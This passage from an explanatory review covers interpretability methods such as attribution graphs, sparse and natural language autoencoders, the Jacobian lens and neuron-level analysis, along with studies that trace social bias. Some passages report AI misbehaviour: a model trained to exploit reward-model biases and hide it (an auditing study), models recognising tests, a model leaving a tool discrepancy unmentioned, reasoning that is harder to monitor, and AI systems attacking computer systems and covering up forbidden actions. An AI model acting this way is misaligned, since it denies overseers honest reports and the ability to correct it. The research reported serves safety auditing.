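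For one prompt, the researchers then hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. Every remaining connection between features is linear, so one feature's effect on another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a connection weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2 to the next feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the input tokens through the features to the logits, with extra nodes for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. They delete the weakest arrows and test the rest by changing features in the original model.

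*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used such a graph to study Claude Opus 4.6 as it solved an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. At the answer, these outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. Someone reading only the reply couldn't have known that the model had worked out the answer in advance.

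The graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why heads attended where they did. Later work by Kamath and colleagues partly addresses this. The graphs also often fail to explain the model's behavior; in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

### Reconstruction errors and practical tests

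SAEs don't reproduce activations exactly, and small errors can make a model's predictions much worse. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), putting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made the model's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

The usual measure makes this hard to see because it compares using the SAE with setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the SAE and 10 with zeros. The SAE avoids 95 percent of the damage caused by zeroing, but a loss of 2.4 may correspond to a far weaker model. SAEs have improved since 2024, but at the end of 2025 Nanda and colleagues still saw no sign that the error would go away.

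The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to which Nanda and colleagues belong, tested whether an imperfect dictionary could still be useful for practical tasks and published mostly negative results in March 2025. The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but it generally didn't. Using SAEs to make models forget selected knowledge also gave poor results.

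Nanda and colleagues defend a narrower use of SAEs, to discover things researchers weren't looking for. SAEs have helped find features that distinguish people a model knows facts about from people it doesn't, for example, and signs that a model plans ahead. Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples of a concept instead when researchers already know they want to study it. The evaluation-awareness vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from two prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

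### Readable features in random networks

A feature that people can describe may also reflect something other than learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described what each feature responded to, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated the feature.

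In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained network. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

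A random network can yield readable features because it still treats the same token consistently. If "nurse" always enters as the same vector, random layers will usually turn it into something recognisable, and an SAE can learn a feature for "nurse". To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for one active equally on eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but stayed lower in the random ones and didn't rise in this way.

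The result is therefore stronger evidence against the scoring method than against SAEs. Heap and colleagues say that some features in trained models clearly come from learning, and that an SAE on a random network may faithfully describe the little that such a network does. But a high average score can't show that a dictionary has captured learned computation, which is why comparisons with random networks are recommended in the dead-salmon critique.

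### Circles and curves

Some concepts need more than one dimension. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that several language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle, as the modular addition networks did with numbers. A circle suits questions such as "What is two days after Saturday?", because the answer requires going from the end of the week back to the beginning. An SAE can represent the circle with seven features, one per day, but a list of those features doesn't show that Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday.

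*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters already in the line and represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. SAE features each cover a stretch of the curve, so one is active for short lines, for example, and another for slightly longer ones.

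Defenders of linear representations can reply that a circle lies in a plane, so the model still stores "day of the week" in a small, fixed subspace, where researchers can read and change it. This supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which concepts are represented by subspaces instead of single directions. The weaker version drops the assumption that one number per concept is enough, which the standard SAE objective was designed around.

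### Natural language autoencoders

All these methods leave someone to work out what a direction means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Their natural language autoencoder has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation z of a few hundred words. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one where h came from, reads z and tries to produce h again. Both modules learn to reduce the same error:

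‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between its output and the activation h. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

Neither step requires the explanation to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbaliser for straying too far. The explanations accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80 percent after reinforcement learning.

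To check that the explanations weren't a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. They also edited an explanation and used the change to steer the model. Opus 4.6 had completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the original activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some verses were odd.

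### What the explanations found in audits

Before the release of Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, Russian appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The auditors then suspected, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

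A more controlled test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden flaw. Researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the reason for this behaviour. With the natural language autoencoder, they could succeed without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

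In this comparison, the verbaliser could have supplied some of the knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activation. The researchers trained both tools on general text, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. This setup is realistic for a developer auditing its own model. When agents could search only the collection of texts that contained the fictional documents, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

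Explanations also contained false statements at a substantial rate, which didn't fall as reconstruction improved. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular source that the text never mentioned. Training can reward a false detail like this because, if the source's name is associated with Korean history, it helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens.

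These checks work for claims about the input, because anyone can compare those claims with the text, but not for claims about what the model "believes." The researchers tested those indirectly by measuring how often explanations mentioned that the model was being tested. Such mentions exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never wrote that it was being tested. They appeared in 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions, and generally became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the explanations track something in the model, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

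### The Jacobian lens

A simpler way to get words from an activation is to find which words it tends to make the model output later. The older logit lens applies the model's final step directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. It works badly in early layers if later ones store the same information in different directions.

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. The lens averages these slopes over 1,000 prompts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

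J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Here norm is the usual rescaling and W_U contains the vectors u for all tokens. Suppose later layers move the first entry of a two-entry vector into the second, and the vector u for "rabbit" is (0, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "rabbit" a score of 0 for an activation of (3, 0). The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (0, 3), so it gives a score of 3.

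When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

Other interventions suggest that these words matter more for some kinds of processing than others. When researchers suppressed the directions, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention on a model that had been given a Spanish passage. The intervention changed the model's answer to a question about the passage to "Victor Hugo", a French author, but the model still continued the passage in good Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations to the "global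 workspace" that one theory of the brain says makes information available for reasoning and speech. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations.

Because J is an average, the lens shows what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts. This may differ from the activation's effect in the prompt being studied. The basic version covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

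It may not work on every model either. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These are small, old models, and researchers first developed the logit lens on GPT-2, so the comparison may favour the logit lens. Still, the result shows that the correction can make the lens worse. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy slopes to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate J for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

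### Two research groups change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that completely reverse-engineering networks was no longer its main goal. Nanda and colleagues write that progress had disappointed them, citing obstacles such as superposition across layers, persistent errors in SAEs, and backup components that obscure the effects of interventions. Models had also begun to show safety-relevant behaviour, such as recognising when they were being tested, that researchers could study without understanding the whole network.

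The team now picks a practical problem, defines a task that measures progress on it and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. Nanda and colleagues think they would have noticed the limits of SAEs sooner if they had worked this way in 2024. At the time, they mainly measured how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. They don't rule out the more ambitious programme succeeding with time.

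Critics worry about what such tasks leave out. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important discoveries rarely come from planning for impact, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that research judged by such tasks survives if it beats simpler methods on a metric, whether or not it produces understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose explanations nobody can trace to particular parts of an activation. The objection is fair if the aim is a faithful account of the computation, but an auditor who uses an explanation to find a faulty training example, and then checks the example, doesn't need such an account.

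Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to develop SAEs and attribution graphs, described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and fully explain how these interact. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models reason and generalise.

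One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did in a particular incident, and they can't wait for a complete account of the network.

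## Can individual neurons be understood on their own?

Researchers can read an MLP neuron's activation directly from the network, whereas sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders require training a second model first. Neurons would therefore be the obvious thing to study if people could make sense of them. By 2023 most researchers had turned to other units because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

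Anthropic gave two examples that year. One neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional image network from 2014, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Ratings of whole sets of neurons were also discouraging. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model got 0 out of a possible 14 points, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project he had started at OpenAI, which used a language model to describe neurons, found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

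The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two neurons could represent "medical" as (0.7, 0.7) and "female" as (0.7, −0.7). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet each neuron's activation depends on both. A researcher could separate the features completely by using these two directions as the axes.

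### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the entries of an MLP's output vector instead of its hidden units. Each hidden unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which favors aligning useful quantities with individual units during training. Each entry of the output vector is a sum over all the hidden units, so there is no similar pressure to align useful quantities with individual entries. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output entries.

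The main test was verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and m is the difference between the two logits. The researchers gave each neuron the score

score = (activation for "The parents" − activation for "The parent") × slope of m

where the slope is the change in m per unit of activation, calculated with the attention weights and other nonlinear factors held fixed. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the rest to their average activations and measured how much of the preference survived:

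faithfulness = (m of circuit − m of empty circuit) / (m of full model − m of empty circuit)

In the empty circuit, every neuron has its average value. If m is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. Faithfulness here means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying an explanation is faithful. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and setting those neurons, rather than the others, to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits of SAE features needed about as many units.

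Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

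The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left out 234 others, so the example doesn't show that the whole circuit is readable. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata helped to make the cat-and-car neuron famous in a 2020 paper. In October 2026, when he was at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, he argued that he and others had misread it. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the neuron. The older method, feature visualisation, adjusts a synthetic image step by step to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1's training set contains so many cats and dogs, these images tend to develop whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron represents animals.

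Cammarata's team made the synthetic images activate the neuron more like real photographs do, and also looked at what suppresses it. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat all activated it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it. The team concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. The flames and water jets are evidence for this new description because they are neither cats nor cars, although it's always possible to find something that a handful of pictures have in common.

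The 2020 paper also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. This was the original example of superposition, and Cammarata says it is the only circuit of its kind he knows of. In the new analysis, the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, including a car.

The whole last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed nearly impossible to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of its neurons were easy to interpret after the kind of architectural changes designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, with the same training data and model size. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a single neuron covering many kinds of car in small versions split into neurons for specific cars in larger ones.

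高 describes a harsher test in which his team cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, these ten should have combined unrelated things. Instead, each covered a broader but still coherent category, such as curves and rings at every angle.

This is good evidence that a lack of space doesn't always make neurons incoherent. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the toy models of 2022 predict superposition only for rarely active features. Curves occur in almost every photograph, whereas a language model has to store many facts that almost never come up.

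### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one narrow feature, then extends to related features during training, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

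This explanation is risky because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. But researchers can test it by watching the neuron during training, since the offshoots should appear in order, each next to something the neuron already detected. Cammarata says he sees this, even in the least readable neurons he can find in a retrained InceptionV1 with the original design.

A neuron's activation can be ambiguous even if the neuron has an orderly history. When the neuron in the example is active, someone has to look at the text, or at the other neurons, to tell whether a pair of letters or a phrase about home repairs activated it.

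### Ninety percent of neuron poles

Most current language models use a more complicated neuron than the original transformer did:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

Here "gate" and "up" are dot products of the incoming vector with two learned vectors. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If gate is 3 and up is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If up is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. The two signs can mean different things, so Cammarata counts them as separate "poles".

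From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. The figures also depend on what counts as one job, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata acknowledges this and considers a single score fairly unimportant, but included one because early readers wanted at least a rough number. The contrast with the 2023 figure of 1.7 percent is hard to interpret because the models, the tools and the standard have all changed.

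### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, provide more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs. For every token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent, so the weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, contribute fairly little to the model's predictions.

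Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also included baselines that used random directions in place of neurons. This control is important because a grouping method might find a few clear modes even in random directions, just as SAEs trained on random networks had produced features that were easy to describe.

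Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text, which is an easy contrast. Telling Colorado from random text is simpler than telling it from Utah.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73 percent of the damage that removing the neuron had caused, as a share of the most that could be repaired. If removal raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that is repairable, the simulation recovers about 0.006.
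- Agents used what they had learned to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative of these because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses. But it covers only strong activations, and the simulation leaves a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired.

### What a neuron adds

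Most descriptions of a neuron cover what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also examined what it contributes in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens to find which words this vector makes more likely.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely as output. An earlier automatic description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention "John".

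Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This doesn't conflict with the 2023 reports, since a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still add only one concept each time. The figure depends on how well the lens reads the vectors.

Shone and Dunlap examined two other objections to studying neurons. Some researchers believed that the meaning of a vector changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons across the model. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Other researchers had noticed that recalling a fact involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap also usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

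Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested practical uses of individual neurons. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### Larger models use more neurons

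The sparsity result from Goodfire came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each one needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

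| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The low figure for Goodfire's model depends partly on which neurons its researchers counted. Each layer has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and the researchers left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that the model keeps from about 8 to about 18 percent. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent.

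The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded to an unusually narrow range of tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

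The title "LLMs are not already clean" goes further than these results support. The results concern how many neurons a model needs, not how many functions each neuron has. A model could need 286,000 neurons that are all easy to describe. A test of the 90 percent estimate itself is planned.

### Other objections

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results may depend on the text researchers used. A neuron that seems to be about Colorado in ordinary documents could play another role in gibberish, in a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, or in a puzzle whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. Nobody has shown that descriptions fail on such text, but one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters whether they do.

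Other researchers doubt the larger conclusion. According to Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. His figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90 percent, because describing most of a model's parts is different from understanding how they work together.

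Money is also at stake. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The commercial interest makes replication by others more valuable, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, published their results before Cammarata's essay appeared.

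### From a neuron to a decision

A correct description of every neuron would still leave much of a decision unexplained. Suppose that after "The nurse said that", a thousand neurons each add 0.002 to D, the model's preference for "she" over "he". Together they add 2, which is roughly the whole preference measured in GPT-2. Removing any one of them would barely change D, and a list of a thousand accurate descriptions would be too long to use. A researcher could summarise the neurons in a phrase if most of them responded to "female-dominated occupation", but no short summary would be accurate if they responded to hundreds of different things.

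Explaining a single contrast takes fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for the choice between "is" and "are", whereas the counts in the hundreds of thousands are for preserving all of a model's predictions. Arora and colleagues also ablated neurons by replacing their activations with averages, while the larger counts come from setting them to zero. Even a small circuit may be only one of several that work equally well.

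Connections between neurons make the problem much harder. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons for verb agreement and removed connections instead of neurons. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80 percent of the preference.

Some of the connections in a model may also be accidental. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, 36,864 neurons communicate through a vector with 768 entries. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still regard neurons as polysemantic, but they describe a problem that would remain even if every component had one clear meaning. A large weight can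 link two unrelated components because all the components share the limited space of the residual stream. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many of the links between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were never used in millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together. Someone who tries to work out a model's mechanism from its weights alone could mistake such links for part of it.

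## Can a biased decision be traced to its cause?

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a higher probability than "he". To find the cause, someone could search the model for the components that carry this association, or the training data for the documents the model learned it from. If the model can discuss its decisions, they could also read its explanation. Researchers have tried all three approaches, on pronouns and on decisions with higher stakes, such as which job applicants get an interview.

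### Causal mediation analysis

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to separate the paths by which a cause produces an effect. A drug may act on an illness directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may affect the illness too. The aspirin is then a mediator. In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, treating attention heads and neurons as mediators between the noun and the pronoun.

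They measured bias as a ratio, y = p(he)/p(she), which equals e^(−D). For the nurse prompt, y is 3.1/22.4, or 0.14. The analysis then takes three steps:

1. Swap the noun. With "man" in place of "nurse", y rises to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
2. Restore "nurse", but give one component the activation it had for "man". The relative change in y is the indirect effect, which passes through that component.
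3. Swap the noun again, but hold the component at its value for "nurse". This gives the direct effect, which reaches the pronoun by every other path.

Step 2 is a form of activation patching. Suppose it doubles y from 0.14 to 0.28. The indirect effect is then 1, about 1 percent of the total effect. Measured in D, the same patch moves the preference by 0.69 out of 4.55, or 15 percent, so a component can look negligible or important depending on the scale.

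Vig and colleagues tested neurons with 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, where the model first processes the profession. To test attention, they used longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". These effects were concentrated in the middle layers, and changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing them all. A copy of the model with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on the profession prompts, compared with 112 for the trained model, so the association came from training.

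The choice of "man" limits what these results show about bias, because the word is male by definition, whereas "nurse" is female only by stereotype. A head that carries gender from noun to pronoun will have a large indirect effect whether the gender comes from definition or stereotype, and the model needs such a head to write "he" after "The man said that". The analysis therefore finds the path that all gender information takes through the network, including but not limited to the stereotype.

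### Does a bias have a fixed location?

Later studies have found social bias in different layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. One found that the attention heads linked to gender bias in GPT-2 were mostly in the last four layers, not in the middle. Others located bias in the last third of the layers in GPT-J and Llama, and in the last layer of BERT. Studies of neurons mostly found bias in the final layers, though in some models the neurons were in both the early and late layers. Since results differ even for the same model, GPT-2, at least some of the variation must come from the method.

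Knowing where a bias is located in a model can still be useful if disabling the components there reduces the bias and changes little else. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which masking a few attention heads reduced measured bias with little loss of general performance.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, got a less encouraging result. They studied models' tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". They tested four models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3 8B, on 660 prompts covering 165 identities, from religions to professions. For each connection between a model's components, they estimated how much the positive or negative tone of the next word would change if they replaced the connection's activation with its activation from an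 altered prompt.

The most important connections were few and mostly in the middle and late layers, but which ones they were depended on whether the altered prompt replaced the identity with a meaningless word or swapped "we" for "they". They also changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models, both in training aimed at reducing bias and in a control that used the complete works of Shakespeare.

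Patching the selected connections reduced the bias more than patching random ones did, but it also substantially worsened the models' grammar judgements, common-sense completions and general text prediction. Prama and colleagues conclude that the connections contribute to both the bias and ordinary language processing. The drop in measured bias is hard to interpret, because becoming worse at predicting text could by itself have changed the models' tone.

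### What does a "bias head" score measure?

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines a recent method that asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines to pick. The method scores each head separately on the two kinds of answer. Heads that score high on unfair answers but not on fair ones count as bias heads, and the method sets their output to zero.

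Alam suspected that the bias scores tracked the length of the answer, since picking a group takes few words and declining politely takes many. Scores based on length alone had a correlation of −0.95 with the bias scores in Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. Four further checks also suggested that the bias scores tracked length.

An experiment then ruled out answer length as the explanation. Alam asked Qwen the same questions but told it to answer either in one short sentence or in detail. Among the short answers, which averaged ten tokens, length explained only 1 percent of the variation in the heads' scores, while the scores still followed the fair and unfair labels. Across all the answers, the type of prompt explained 64 percent of the variation. The scores had correlated strongly with length because different prompts led to answers of different lengths.

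The scores had not been shown to measure bias either. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the label "unfair" coincided with the presence of a group's name. A head that only helps the model write the word "women" would therefore get the same score as one that produces a prejudice, and no analysis of these answers alone can tell the two apart.

Removing bias heads did not make the models less unfair, whichever set Alam removed. Removing heads chosen instead for high scores on fair answers stopped the models from declining to answer, so the experiment could detect effects of that size. In one test on Llama, unfairness seemed to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but 31 percent of the answers had become impossible to classify, and Alam excluded the result, attributing it to damage to the model.

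The audit used 60 questions to select the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and covered two models. It gives good reason to distrust any claim about bias heads that rests on a correlation between a head's score and a label, but it doesn't refute every claim about them.

### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

A bias that appears only in some contexts is also hard to detect from its effects. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked them to decide whom to interview. Every prompt included an instruction against bias, and the researchers averaged the results over four versions of that instruction.

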